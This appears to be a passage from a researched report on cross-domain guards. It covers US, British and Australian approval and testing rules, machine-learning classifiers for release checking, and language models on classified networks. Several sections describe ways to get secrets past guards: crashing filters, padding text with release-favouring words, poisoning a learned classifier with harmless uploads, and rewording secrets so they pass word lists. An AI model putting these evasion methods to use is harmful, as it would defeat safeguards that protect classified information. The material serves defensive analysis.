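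7. A reviewer looks at the new picture and approves it (9).
8. The orchestration engine confirms that every step has finished in the right order and approved the file. The guard logs the results and sends the picture through a diode (7, 26, 29).

The officer forgot about the thumbnail, but the guard removed it without having to recognise the antenna. But if the antenna's reflection is still visible in the floodwater, only the reviewer has much chance of stopping the picture.

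Suppose a second photograph has a damaged compression table, and the decoding filter in step 3 crashes when it tries to read the table. The damage could be an accident or a failed attempt to take over the filter. Because the filter runs in its own process, the rest of the guard keeps working. The filter has produced no grid, so step 4 has no input. The orchestration engine records an error rather than a rejection, and the guard quarantines the photograph.

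The guard should not send the photograph straight to the filter in step 6, even though that filter still works. It would then have only one JPEG filter, and an attacker could choose which one by crashing the other. The guard should not send the photograph to the reviewer either, although a crash may look like a case that the software cannot decide. The reviewer's viewing program might have the same flaw, and the picture on the screen would not show what made the filter crash.

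The guard can restart the filter and continue with other files. But it should not keep retrying the damaged photograph, and an administrator should look into repeated crashes from one sender. An attacker who can keep submitting files and learn whether each one crashed the filter can gradually work out how to take control of the filter.

### Britain, Australia and NATO

Allied governments have published their own rules, which are shorter than AC-4 but follow similar principles. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* explains that Britain's earlier rules consisted of 13 principles, each describing protection against one type of attack. The NCSC guidance of May 2026 largely replaces them for new systems. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the new guidance describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in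 data as it moves, and the NCSC will keep using the 13 principles for its assurance work in the medium term. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), part of the June 2026 edition of Australia's security manual, sets rules for connections between a Secret or Top Secret network and any other security domain. The upward and downward paths must be isolated from each other and have independent security functions, and any diode that controls a one-way gateway at such a connection needs a high-assurance evaluation. The organisation must also compare a sample of logged events with its transfer policy at least every three months, which could catch a rule that somebody forgot to remove after an exercise. NATO has published a standard format for security labels, but no comparable rules for designing a guard.

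## How a guard is tested, approved and kept approved

A guard that follows the Raise the Bar design rules still needs several approvals before anyone may connect it to a classified network. In the US Defense Department, a laboratory tests the product, a second team tests the installed guard, and officials decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The guard's owner then has to renew the approval every year.

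### Who approves guards

The department sets the rules centrally because the risk is shared. A base that connects SIPRNet to an unclassified network benefits from the link, but a weak guard there exposes everyone else on SIPRNet. A working group drawn from across the department, the DSAWG, therefore makes the main decisions. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, calls the group the "community jury for evaluating risk" in its *DSAWG Overview*.

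In the 1990s the process depended on the networks' classification. A March 1997 memorandum dealt with Secret and Below Interoperability (SABI), which covered connections between networks no higher than Secret, and a second memorandum reaffirmed SABI in May 1998. A parallel process, TSABI, covered connections to Top Secret intelligence networks. Owl Cyber Defense's *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* describes both names as officially retired, though the Army was still using "SABI" in 2024.

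The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies later created a joint office, the Unified Cross Domain Management Office, whose charter dates from March 2007. It kept the baseline list, the official list of cross-domain solutions available for deployment. The NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office (NCDSMO) replaced the joint office. According to Adam, the NCDSMO began operating in 2017 and was formally established on 15 February 2019. In January 2022, National Security Memorandum 8 (NSM-8) confirmed its authority at the national level, including its control of the testing programme.

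In June 2026, a White House memorandum replaced NSM-8 and rescinded the 1990 directive under which the office had operated. But it leaves the NSA's director with nearly the same tasks, so the testing programme should continue on a new legal basis.

The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), better known as DoD Instruction 8540.01, sets out the department's own procedure. Its last amendment, in August 2017, was administrative, so the instruction still assigns duties to the joint office that the NCDSMO replaced. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* lists no revision of the instruction in 2025 or in 2026 up to 3 August, but the changelog is incomplete, as it omits the June 2026 memorandum.

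### Buy, modify or build

Suppose a Navy logistics command wants to send ships' arrival times automatically from SIPRNet to port authorities on an unclassified network. It first contacts the Navy's cross-domain support office and describes the data, its format, the direction of the flow and the expected volume. The office may conclude that the command does not need a guard.

If it does need one, the instruction sets an order of preference:

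1. a cross-domain service that a central provider already runs
2. a guard hosted by a central provider, with a new flow added if necessary
3. a guard that another organisation already operates
4. a product from the baseline list, used as the laboratory tested it
5. a modified product from the baseline list
6. a new product

A technical advisory board reviews the options, and the DSAWG chooses among them. A product not on the baseline list needs a letter of exception and a plan to replace it with a listed product.

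Adam reduces the choice to buying, modifying or building a guard. Buying is usually the cheapest and fastest option, and he thinks an existing product will most likely meet the need, perhaps with a new ruleset or schema. Modifying a product means sending it back to a laboratory. Building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars, so Adam recommends it only when no existing product would work, even with changes.

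The U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) sets further conditions for Army units. A colonel or a civilian of equivalent rank must sign the request, and must have the authority to commit money to buy and maintain the guard. The unit may not buy the guard until the department has approved it. This presumably stops units from buying an unsuitable guard and then citing the money spent as a reason to approve it.

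### What the laboratory tests

Suppose no existing product can handle the command's messages, and a manufacturer designs a new guard. The design must meet the Raise the Bar requirements and a set of controls from the NIST catalogue.

CNSSI 1253, an instruction issued by the Committee on National Security Systems, governs the choice of controls. Officials first rate the system by how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. These ratings determine a starting set of NIST controls, which a cross-domain overlay dated February 2023 adjusts for guards. For example, a guard that carries urgent tactical data may need a higher availability rating, and therefore more protection against breakdowns. The June 2026 memorandum gave the committee 90 days to review all its instructions and another 90 to make any changes. If the committee used all that time, changes to the overlay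 would be due by about 9 December 2026.

Owl Cyber Defense, which advises customers on getting guards approved, says the design and its paperwork typically take longer than any other stage. The NCDSMO reviews the design and assigns the guard to a certified laboratory. The hands-on assessment then lasts six to nine months, and the agency that wants the guard often pays for it.

The laboratory checks that the guard does what its specification requires. Penetration testers examine the source code and try to defeat the guard's protections. The NSA either does this work or oversees it. The two kinds of test can give different results. For example, the laboratory may confirm that the guard refuses files nested more than three layers deep, but a penetration tester might try a file that lists three layers in its header and contains four.

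The amount of testing depends on what has changed:

| Test | What it covers | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Full laboratory assessment | Every feature, including those the customer will not use | A new guard |
| Delta laboratory assessment | Every change since the last test | A changed version of a tested guard |
| Regression laboratory assessment | Repairs to faults found in a full or delta assessment | The manufacturer's repairs |
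| Modular pipeline component testing | Probably one part of the filter pipeline | Not public; probably a new or changed part |
| Ruleset testing | Probably the configured checks for a flow | Not public; probably a new or changed ruleset |
| Site-based assessment | The guard as configured and installed | A new installation |

Adam's briefing names modular component testing and ruleset testing but does not define them, so the table's entries for them are inferences from their names. It also names developer testing and an extended site assessment, without details. A guard for a weapon or vehicle may need separate tests for safety and for compatibility with the other equipment.

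Suppose a full assessment finds that the new guard releases a file when one of its filters crashes. The manufacturer fixes this, and a regression assessment checks the repair. A year later the manufacturer adds a filter for video, and a delta assessment covers the filter and anything else that has changed. A delta assessment is less work than a full one, but it could miss a problem in an unchanged part, such as the old PDF filter crashing because the video filter uses too much memory.

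The instruction requires laboratory testing for a new technology, a new filter or a significant change to the security configuration. It also requires testing if the advisory board decides that the guard has changed enough to need a new "target of evaluation", the formal definition of what the laboratory is testing. If the laboratory has tested a guard before, only the affected controls need retesting. The board decides how much testing a modified product needs, and the DSAWG settles disputes.

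The difference between a filter and a ruleset can therefore matter a lot to a guard's owner. The logistics command probably needs only a ruleset change to add a port to the list of permitted destinations. But if it wants to send photographs of the quays and the guard has no image filter, it has to wait for a laboratory to test one.

### From the laboratory to a working connection

The laboratory assessment produces a technical risk rating. Owl Cyber Defense says officials consider this rating together with "data risk" and "partner risk", which presumably reflect how sensitive the data is and how far they trust the other network. So the same guard could be acceptable for a link to a close ally's Secret network but not for a link to the internet.

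The command must deal with every high-risk finding from the laboratory before the site assessment. The DSAWG or the department's senior risk committee then issues an interim authorisation so testers can examine the guard while it is connected to the real networks. The testers check the guard's configuration and the security of the systems around it, and may bring in a team to simulate an attack. For a guard inside a vehicle or weapon, they can do this work at the depot where technicians configure it.

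The guard then needs two authorisations. The official responsible for the command's system gives an authorisation to operate after considering the risk to the command. The DSAWG or the risk committee then gives a cross-domain authorisation after considering the risk to the whole department. Finally, the network provider, such as DISA, approves the connection. The intelligence agencies have their own procedures for Top Secret intelligence networks.

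If the command has an urgent need that cannot wait for the normal process, the chair of the DSAWG can grant an interim authorisation, within 24 to 48 hours if necessary. The chair must consult more senior officials about high-risk connections, and the full working group reviews the case afterward.

### Keeping the approval

A cross-domain authorisation lasts up to three years, but the owner has to revalidate it every year. The responsible official confirms that the command still needs the guard, that the guard's security configuration has not changed, and that no central service could replace it. The owner also assesses the guard for vulnerabilities. Outside inspectors visit during the first year and then at least once every three years.

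DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide (CPG)* (2020) adds a weekly report on connection approvals that expire within 90 days. If an approval lapses, the command that defends the department's networks can order a temporary disconnection. Owners need permission before they change a working guard, and anyone who finds a guard operating without approval must report it immediately.

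These checks are better at detecting unauthorised changes than outdated rules. If nobody removes a rule made for a two-week exercise, the official can still truthfully report at the next revalidation that the configuration has not changed. The instruction also requires the information's owner to confirm each year that the mission still needs the flow. That could catch the outdated rule, but only if the owner reviews each flow separately instead of just confirming that the guard is still useful.

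The office in charge of the baseline list moves a guard from it to a "sunset list" when the manufacturer stops supporting parts of the guard, a newer version replaces it, nobody needs its functions, or it has serious security problems. Organisations can then no longer install new copies and must replace the ones they have by an agreed date. To keep using the guard past that date, an organisation normally has to request an exception at least a year in advance.

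### What approval means

The product, its ruleset and its installation each need separate approval. In the example, the laboratory found that the product worked as specified. The cross-domain authorisation covers particular flows, such as arrival messages from Secret to Unclassified through a named set of filters. The site assessment showed that the guard at this base had the approved configuration. Another base that buys the same guard can reuse the laboratory's evidence, but it needs its own site assessment and authorisation.

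The main exception is for identical copies. For example, the Army can approve a guard design once for all its Abrams tanks. The DSAWG allows this only if the copies have the same hardware, software, configuration, data flows and classification levels, and face a matching level of risk. It also limits the number of copies, and the owner must track each one.

Connecting two approved guards in a chain does not automatically make the chain approved. Suppose one guard connects a Top Secret network to a Secret one, and another connects the Secret network to an unclassified one. The instruction allows information to travel down this route only if a separate device enforces the rules at each step. It also recommends considering a different product for each step. If both guards were the same product, an attacker could use one flaw to get through both.

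An approved guard may still have faults. The official who authorises it formally accepts the remaining risk to the organisation, other organisations and the country. Approving a guard with a known minor weakness can be reasonable if the mission is important and the alternative is carrying discs by hand.

The instruction also sets no maximum rate of false releases. Even a perfect test result would leave considerable uncertainty about this rate. Suppose a guard stops all 1,000 forbidden messages that a laboratory sends it. A guard that releases 0.3% of forbidden messages would still pass this test about 5% of the time (0.997^1000), so the laboratory could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. If the guard receives 50 forbidden messages a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean about one false release a week. The calculation assumes that the test messages resemble the real ones, which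 is hard to ensure for free text and impossible to guarantee for an attacker's messages.

### The move to central guards

The department now wants most organisations to share centrally run "enterprise" guards instead of installing their own. Adam reports that authorising officials are pushing strongly for this to reduce the long-term costs of security and maintenance. Army units need an exemption to install a separate guard. In January 2025 the Army also put all its requests for cloud-based cross-domain solutions under a single committee, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army CIO Issues Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy*.

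Sharing a guard saves a lot of paperwork. If the logistics command's messages fit a flow that the central provider is already authorised to handle, the guard needs no further approval. The command only has to sign a service agreement and update its records.

The effect of centralisation on security is less clear. Suppose each guard has a 2% chance of being seriously misconfigured in a given year. With 100 separate guards, there is an 87% chance that at least one is misconfigured (1 − 0.98^100). With five central guards, the chance is about 10%. But each central guard carries 20 times as much traffic, so the expected share of traffic that passes through a misconfigured guard is still 2%. Centralisation reduces this share only if the central staff make fewer mistakes per guard. They probably do, since they have more practice and can afford more monitoring, but a central guard is also a more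 attractive target.

### Is the process worth the delay?

One argument for such a demanding process is that many earlier guards were poor. The U.S. Army policy describes past cross-domain solutions as "deficient from a development, deployment and use perspective". The NSA evidently still saw a serious problem in 2023, when it issued an emergency directive on reducing the risk from cross-domain solutions for networks accessible from the internet. Independent testers can also find faults that a manufacturer has missed, as the NATO tester did with the Fox DataDiode.

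There is much less public evidence about how well the American laboratories do this. Owl Cyber Defense calls their assessment unusually opaque, and outsiders cannot compare the failure rates of guards before and after the NSA took over the programme. The main arguments for the process are therefore the poor quality of earlier guards and the harm that one bad guard could do to a shared network.

There is more direct evidence that the process is slow and costly. The estimate of two to five years for a new guard is official, and the figure of six to nine months in the laboratory comes from Owl, a company with long experience of the process. Owl's business gives it some reason to emphasise the difficulty, but the existence of an emergency route also suggests that the normal one is too slow for some missions. Brown and Charlebois noted in 2010 that the need for recertification discouraged changes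 to filters.

Without an approved guard, people often fall back on slower methods. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how DISA's software developers often had to burn CDs by hand to move data between unclassified and classified systems. In June 2025, DISA announced that it had approval to use Amazon's cross-domain service for this work. The announcement does not give the length of the approval process, so it is better evidence of the extra work caused by lacking a guard than of the effort needed to test one.

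The official estimate also covers design and construction, which would take time under any rules. Complaints about delay are fairer when they concern updates to existing guards. If a manufacturer submits a new version every year and each assessment takes six to nine months, customers receive code that is already six to nine months old, and it is 18 to 21 months old by the time the next version arrives. Delta assessments may well be quicker, and urgent patches need not wait for the yearly version, but a filter for a new file format or a better way of detecting hidden data would have to.

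## Learned classifiers for release checking, 2010 to 2025

Learned classifiers are programs trained on labelled examples. Slow certification can keep better filters, including these, out of a guard. Researchers in Canada, Norway and the United States have tested them on government documents since 2010. They do much better than guessing when new documents resemble the training documents, but some do hardly better than guessing when the subject changes.

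### The Canadian experiments

Brown and Charlebois believed that their 2010 experiments were the first to give accuracy figures for this task. Using documents that were still secret would have made their results classified too, so they turned to the Digital National Security Archive, which then held more than 80,000 government documents on US foreign policy since the Second World War. Many of its declassified documents still show their original classification. Brown and Charlebois treated those labels as correct, though they thought some were probably wrong.

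The study used 248 documents on Afghanistan from the 1980s, 176 on China from the 1990s and 262 on the Philippines from 1973 to 1981. Documents marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret all counted as "Classified". Half of each collection was classified, so guessing would be right about half the time.

The classifiers worked from short abstracts of the documents, whereas a guard has to judge the original text. *DISC*, a 2024 paper by Bass, Albanese and Zampieri on a later dataset from the same archive, describes the abstracts as part of the archive's index, so an archivist probably wrote them after the information was no longer secret.

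Each classifier ignored the order of the words and gave every word in a document a weight:

weight of word t in document d = n(t, d) × log(N / n(t)),

where n(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(t) is the number of documents that contain the word. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. A rare word that occurs several times in one document gets a high weight there.

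Brown and Charlebois compared three ways of learning from these weights. The nearest-neighbour method finds the five training documents most similar to the new one and gives it their majority label. Naive Bayes estimates how much more often each word occurs in classified texts than in unclassified ones and combines these ratios as if the words occurred independently. A support vector machine treats each document as a point in a space with one dimension per word and finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between classified and unclassified points.

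To test a method, they split a collection into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been tested. Accuracy was near 80%, but for a guard it is more useful to report the two kinds of error separately. Each cell below gives the share of classified documents that the method labelled unclassified, then the share of unclassified documents that it labelled classified.

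| Collection | Nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 16.9% / 23.4% | 12.9% / 25.0% | 11.2% / 27.4% |
| China | 19.3% / 19.9% | 17.0% / 17.6% | 17.0% / 22.7% |
| Philippines | 14.5% / 35.9% | 6.9% / 35.1% | 16.8% / 14.5% |

If a guard had relied on these classifiers alone, it would have released between 7% and 19% of the classified documents. An administrator could lower that share by moving the threshold, but the guard would then wrongly block more documents. Brown and Charlebois did not adjust the threshold because they wanted the highest total accuracy.

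The collections were also small. The 12.9% for naive Bayes on Afghanistan is 16 of 124 documents, and chance alone could move that figure by about six percentage points either way. Each test was repeated with 25 different random splits, but every split reused the same documents.

The even split between classified and unclassified documents makes the results look more useful than they would be in service. In the illustrative flow used earlier, 50 of 10,000 daily messages should not be released. At the Afghanistan error rates, naive Bayes would catch about 44 of the 50 but also flag nearly 2,500 harmless messages. Reviewing every flagged message at three minutes each would take about 127 hours a day, and only one alarm in 58 would be true.

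The most informative word in the Afghanistan collection was "refugee", presumably because officials classified reports about refugees less often than reports about weapons or negotiations. The word is a sensible clue, but it indicates the subject of a report, not whether a particular sentence would do harm. Adding sequences of up to five words gave no consistent improvement, and discarding 90% of the words reduced accuracy by less than five percentage points. Together, these results suggest that the classifiers learned mainly which subjects officials tended to classify.

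### Letting the classifier answer "unknown"

Each method also produces a measure of confidence. For nearest neighbours it is the share of the five neighbours that agree, and for a support vector machine it is the distance from the boundary. Brown and Charlebois used these measures to let the classifier leave the most doubtful documents unlabelled. They got the steadiest results by averaging the confidence of naive Bayes and the support vector machine:

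| Collection | Left unlabelled for a 15% error rate | Left unlabelled for a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 12% | 36% |
| China | 10% | 23% |
| Philippines | 4% | 26% |

A single method could do much worse. On the Philippines collection, naive Bayes alone had to leave 45% of the documents unlabelled to reach a 10% error rate, and nearest neighbours 65%.

In a guard, documents the classifier left unlabelled would go to a human reviewer. Out of 1,000 documents like those on Afghanistan, reviewers would get 360 and the classifier would label the other 640, getting 64 wrong. If it had to label all 1,000, it would get about 190 wrong. The classifier would therefore have mislabelled about a third of the documents sent to reviewers, compared with about a fifth of all documents. This makes the confidence measure useful, although the classifier would have labelled most of the reviewers'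 documents correctly.

The 10% error rate combines false releases with false blocks, so a guard's owner cannot use it to work out how many secrets would get out. It was also measured on test documents that covered the same subject and came from the same years as the training documents. A classifier can be confident and wrong about a document on a subject missing from its training documents, and that document would then not reach a reviewer.

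### New topics and changed policies

Brown and Charlebois tested this kind of change by training the classifiers on two countries and running them on the third. In many cases the accuracy was hardly better than guessing. A word that indicates classified content in a report about the Philippines may not indicate it in a report about China.

Brown and Charlebois proposed a two-stage remedy. A first classifier identifies the document's subject, and a second one, trained on that subject, decides the classification. In the first stage, naive Bayes assigned 98.7% of the documents to the right country, but there were only three countries to choose from. Because a document can have several subjects, the design can give weight to several second-stage classifiers. For example, a report on an ally's purchase of artillery for Afghanistan concerns weapons, the ally and Afghanistan. Brown and Charlebois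 left open how to choose the list of subjects for a real network.

Classifiers trained on Philippines documents from 1973 to 1981, when President Marcos ruled under martial law, did significantly worse on documents from 1982 to 1986.

Brown and Charlebois used the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 for a sharper test, training classifiers on 202 documents from before the crisis began on 16 October. On documents from the thirteen days of the crisis, naive Bayes and the support vector machine lost little accuracy. On documents from the following two months, all the methods did very poorly and labelled more than 75% of the documents Classified. Only half of those documents were classified, so the methods must have wrongly flagged at least half of the unclassified ones. Brown and Charlebois suggest that the crisis had made previously sensitive policies and actions public, so officials no longer classified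 them.

These errors were on the cautious side, but a change of policy can also cause false releases. In peacetime, the arrival times of supply ships at a port may be unclassified. If a war makes them secret, a classifier trained on years of unclassified examples will keep labelling them Unclassified until somebody retrains it. The State Department had a related problem in its later work on declassifying old cables. According to the American Historical Association, both the cables and the current security concerns differed from those in the training data.

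The design therefore includes regular retraining, and the time this takes depends on the method. By the standard estimate, the training time of a support vector machine grows with the cube of the number of documents, so twice as many documents take eight times as long. Naive Bayes can incorporate a new document by updating its word counts, and a reviewer can see which words led to its decision. For both reasons, Brown and Charlebois would choose it if they had to use a single method. Engelstad (2016) also examined the training time of several methods in *On the Training Time of Machine Learners for Automatic Classification*.

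### A separate module

A filter that needs regular retraining is poorly suited to a certified guard, because the new training data may be out of date by the time a laboratory has retested the guard. This is another reason to run the content analysis outside the guard, as Brown and Charlebois proposed.

They did not specify the details, but the guards they had surveyed could all check labels or metadata, which suggests a simple arrangement. A module on the high side reads the message and writes "Unclassified", "Classified" or "unknown" in a metadata field. A rule in the guard blocks or holds the message unless the field contains "Unclassified". Engineers can add or retrain the module without changing the guard's software. The new rule would probably still need approval, but far less testing than a new filter.

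This arrangement moves part of the decision to a module that has been tested less thoroughly than the guard. An attacker on the high side might forge the module's answer, or get approval for a harmless message and then change the text. A digital signature covering both the answer and the exact message would prevent both attacks unless the attacker controls the module.

The separate module is a sound idea only if the guard treats its "Unclassified" answer as one more condition for release. An attacker who takes over the module can then cancel its protection but still has to pass the guard's own filters. If the answer instead lets a message skip the word search or the human reviewer, the attacker can use the module to get classified information out.

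The company infodas, which sells a two-way guard, has since made a similar proposal. It suggests using AI to check the content of labelled data before it reaches the guard, to protect against dishonest insiders and errors of judgement. Its labels are cryptographically bound to the data, so any change to a file invalidates the label and the guard blocks the file.

### Norwegian work on word lists and context

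The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and universities in Oslo did the most sustained research on classifiers for guards. Their work started from the weakness of labels, which users have to assign to each file by hand. Kongsgård (2017) points out in *Data Loss Prevention for Cross-Domain Information Exchange* that relying on these labels assumes users are honest and never make mistakes.

A classifier could suggest a label while the author is still writing, and it could also check the finished document at the guard. Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues (2015) had the first use in mind in *Automatic security classification by machine learning for cross-domain information exchange*. Suggesting a label to the author probably prevents more honest mistakes, since the author knows the subject and can correct the label at once. Only a check at the guard has much chance of catching an author who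 deliberately mislabels a document.

A classifier with thousands of word weights is much harder to understand than a dirty-word list. In *Advanced Classification Lists (Dirty Word Lists) for Automatic Security Classification* (2015), Engelstad, Hammer and colleagues therefore used machine learning to create the list but kept it short enough for people to inspect.

One method the group used, the lasso, shows how this can work. The classifier gives a document the score

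s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ,

where each x measures how prominent a word is in the document, each w is a learned weight and b is a constant. A positive score means "classified". In training, the lasso looks for the weights that minimise

(error on the training documents) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The second part is a penalty for every weight that differs from zero. A word keeps a weight only if that reduces the error by more than the penalty. As the engineer raises λ, more words drop out, until perhaps a few dozen remain. An officer can read the remaining words and remove any that make no sense, such as the name of a typist who happened to work on secret reports.

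In a learned list of this kind, unlike an ordinary dirty-word list, words can also count in favour of release. This makes it better at handling a codeword that is also the name of a bird, because the surrounding words can outweigh it. An attacker could exploit this by adding words that favour release to a document that should be blocked.

A hypothetical classifier adds 2 to a message's score each time the word "submarine" occurs, subtracts 1.5 each time "refugee" occurs, and blocks messages with positive scores. A message that mentions a submarine once scores 2, and the guard stops it. If the author adds a paragraph that mentions refugees twice, the score falls to −1 and the guard releases the message with the secret still in it. Padding would not get a codeword past an ordinary dirty-word list, which is a good reason to keep the list as a separate check. In 2017 Kongsgård and colleagues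 warned that naive learned checkers are vulnerable to manipulation.

Besides padding a secret document, an author can disguise its contents by summarising it, rewording it or pasting one paragraph of it into a new file. *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2016) describes a system meant to catch such cases. It records which documents enter a working environment, and its classifier uses them as context when judging the documents that people write there.

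For instance, an analyst might import three Secret reports on a submarine patrol and write a summary labelled Unclassified. The summary omits the codeword and mentions only a berth, a date and an order for winter clothing. A classifier trained on the whole network's files might not flag it. But a system that compares the summary with the three reports would detect the same berth, date and number of coats, which is good reason to hold it for review.

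Kongsgård and colleagues found that context improved the detection of mislabelled documents that had been reworded to disguise them. Their 2016 paper mentions an automatic rewriting service and Google's translation service, which they apparently used to produce the disguised versions in bulk. This is a harder test than most filters face, though software may well reword a text differently from a person who knows which fact has to be kept.

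The method depends on complete records of what came in. If the analyst learned about the patrol in a meeting or read the reports on another computer, the system has nothing to compare the summary with. Learning from incoming documents is also risky where outsiders can send some of them. Someone on the low side could train a carelessly designed classifier to treat words from a secret project as ordinary by sending up dozens of harmless documents full of them.

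The 2017 paper combined learned checkers with these controlled environments and demonstrated them on a real collection of classified and unclassified documents. The documents may not have been secret at the time, because the 2016 paper cited the same declassified archive that Brown and Charlebois used.

### Larger datasets and transformer models

Researchers could not easily build on each other's results because they rarely had the same documents. Bass and colleagues contacted the researchers behind earlier studies to ask for their datasets but did not obtain them.

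In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) worked with nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Their classifiers identified 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives. The researchers also found many cables that officials seemed to have labelled inconsistently.

Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Big Text Security Classification*, used much more recent documents, diplomatic cables from 2003 to 2010 that WikiLeaks had published. According to Bass and colleagues, the resulting datasets covered four embassies and had a label for each paragraph, with 21,718 unclassified paragraphs and 9,291 secret ones. Paragraph labels would suit a guard well, since one secret paragraph makes a long document unreleasable. They would also make padding less effective, because harmless paragraphs could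 not outweigh a secret one.

Judging each paragraph separately is not sufficient, however. Bass and colleagues write the relation as an inequality:

classification of a document ≥ the highest classification of any of its paragraphs.

A document can have a higher classification than any of its parts, because harmless facts may reveal a secret when combined. Brown and Charlebois suggested detecting this by classifying a group of documents as a single text, but did not test the idea.

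The DISC dataset, which Bass and colleagues set out to make public, contains 2,450 documents on Afghanistan, China and the Philippines from the archive that the Canadians had used. The archive stores scanned pages, so the team used character recognition to extract the text and a language model to correct the many errors. The corrections read well but are not always right. In the example that the paper presents as free of errors, the extracted text describes the United States selling replacement weapons to a country whose garbled name is almost certainly Israel, but the corrected version changes it to Iran.

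Bass and colleagues then trained several classifiers to separate classified from unclassified documents. They measured the results by the F1 score, which combines precision *p* (the share of documents labelled Classified that really are) with recall *r* (the share of classified documents that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2pr / (p + r).

The classifiers' scores ranged from 0.94 to 0.98. BERT, a transformer (a neural network that processes each word in the context of the words around it), scored 0.98, as did a support vector machine that did not use word order.

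Accuracy was near 80% in 2010, but naive Bayes, one of the methods used then, scored 0.97 on the new dataset. The difference between the 2010 results and these scores must therefore come largely from the documents or the test setup, rather than from better learning methods.

The mixture of countries probably made the task easier. In DISC, 84% of the documents on China are classified, compared with 53% of those on the Philippines and 35% of those on Afghanistan. A program that labelled every document on Afghanistan Unclassified and every other document Classified would be right 68% of the time. The Canadians tested each country separately with equal numbers of classified and unclassified documents, so this shortcut would not have helped their classifiers. The new dataset also had far more training examples.

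Gelbard and Hamilton took on a harder version of the task in *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a September 2025 technical report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. They used DISC but had the classifier choose among several classification levels. The best model, a later transformer called DeBERTa, had an average F1 score of 0.75, with each level counting equally, and found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents. Older methods had similar overall accuracy but found fewer of them.

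Missed documents would be more serious at some guards than at others. If the classifier labels a Top Secret document Secret, a guard between SIPRNet and an unclassified network will still stop it, but a guard between JWICS and SIPRNet may release it.

The 70% is also a rough figure. DISC has only 146 Top Secret documents, so if Gelbard and Hamilton kept a fifth of them for testing, they had about 29, and the margin of error would be around plus or minus 17 percentage points. Of the 146 documents, 132 concern China, so part of the model's success may come from recognising the country.

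### Leftover markings and old secrets

Another problem with the data, according to Gelbard and Hamilton, is that the text may still contain the original classification markings. A page from a secret report usually has "SECRET" at the top and bottom, and character recognition turns the stamp into text. A classifier can then get a high score by finding the stamp. Deleting the word helps, but scanning errors may have turned it into "SECREI", which a simple search misses. The text may also contain less obvious traces, such as a declassification stamp, which only a formerly classified document would need.

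A classifier that relies on classification stamps adds little to a guard, because the label check already handles correctly marked documents. The classifier is needed to catch secret documents whose markings are missing or wrong. In a hypothetical test where 80% of the documents still have a readable stamp, a classifier might be right on 99% of those and 75% of the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 94%, but its 75% accuracy on documents without a readable stamp would better indicate how useful it is in a guard.

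Bass and colleagues describe no step for removing markings. Any markings left in the text could have raised their scores, but this is uncertain because they do not specify whether the classifiers used full texts or abstracts. The one misclassified passage they quote reads like an abstract, which would normally contain no stamps.

That passage, about Taiwan's air defences, also shows a problem with the labels themselves. The archive listed it as Unclassified, and BERT labelled it Classified. Bass and colleagues judged BERT's label correct, partly because a leak in 2023 had shown that assessments of Taiwan's defences were secret. This argument is weak, since an old report based on public facts could well have been unclassified at the time. But neither label can be checked against an authoritative answer. If officials mislabelled 10% of a collection, a perfect classifier would score only 90%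 against their labels, and one that copied their mistakes would score higher. Brown and Charlebois wanted to know how accurately people would classify the same documents, which would have given a fairer standard than perfection.

Even with better labels, declassified archives would contain only the secrets that officials eventually decided were safe to publish. The most sensitive documents may still be closed, and DISC also leaves out documents with blacked-out passages. The training data therefore include few examples of the secrets that governments protect longest, and none about new weapons or operations. The people who wrote these documents were also not trying to get them past a classifier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a classifier would catch a spy who was.

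Gelbard and Hamilton suggest giving the model access to official classification guidelines so that its decisions reflect current policy. For example, it could retrieve the relevant passages when it evaluates a document. An official could then change the rule by revising the guide, without collecting hundreds of new examples and retraining the model. But an outdated guide would then lead to errors by the model as well as by the author, the word list and the reviewer.

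## Language models on classified networks and in release work, 2024 to 2026

The US government runs commercial language models on its classified networks, mainly to help people analyse information and make decisions. The nearest public example of automated release decisions is an older, simpler system, a classifier that the State Department uses to review diplomatic cables from the 1990s.

### Commercial models on classified networks

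American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work.

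The War Department has since signed agreements with other suppliers, which its announcement *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (about May 2026) lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their products will run at Impact Level 6, the department's cloud standard for data up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, which generally refers to more highly classified data. The stated purposes are to bring data together, improve understanding of a situation and support decisions, and do not include moving data between networks.

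These models will still affect guards, because they produce text that people will want to send through them. An analyst might ask for a one-page summary of twenty Secret reports and then want to share the harmless parts with a port authority. Someone has to label that summary, and the model may have reworded a secret so that it contains no dirty words. The volume could be large, since more than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, in its first five months.

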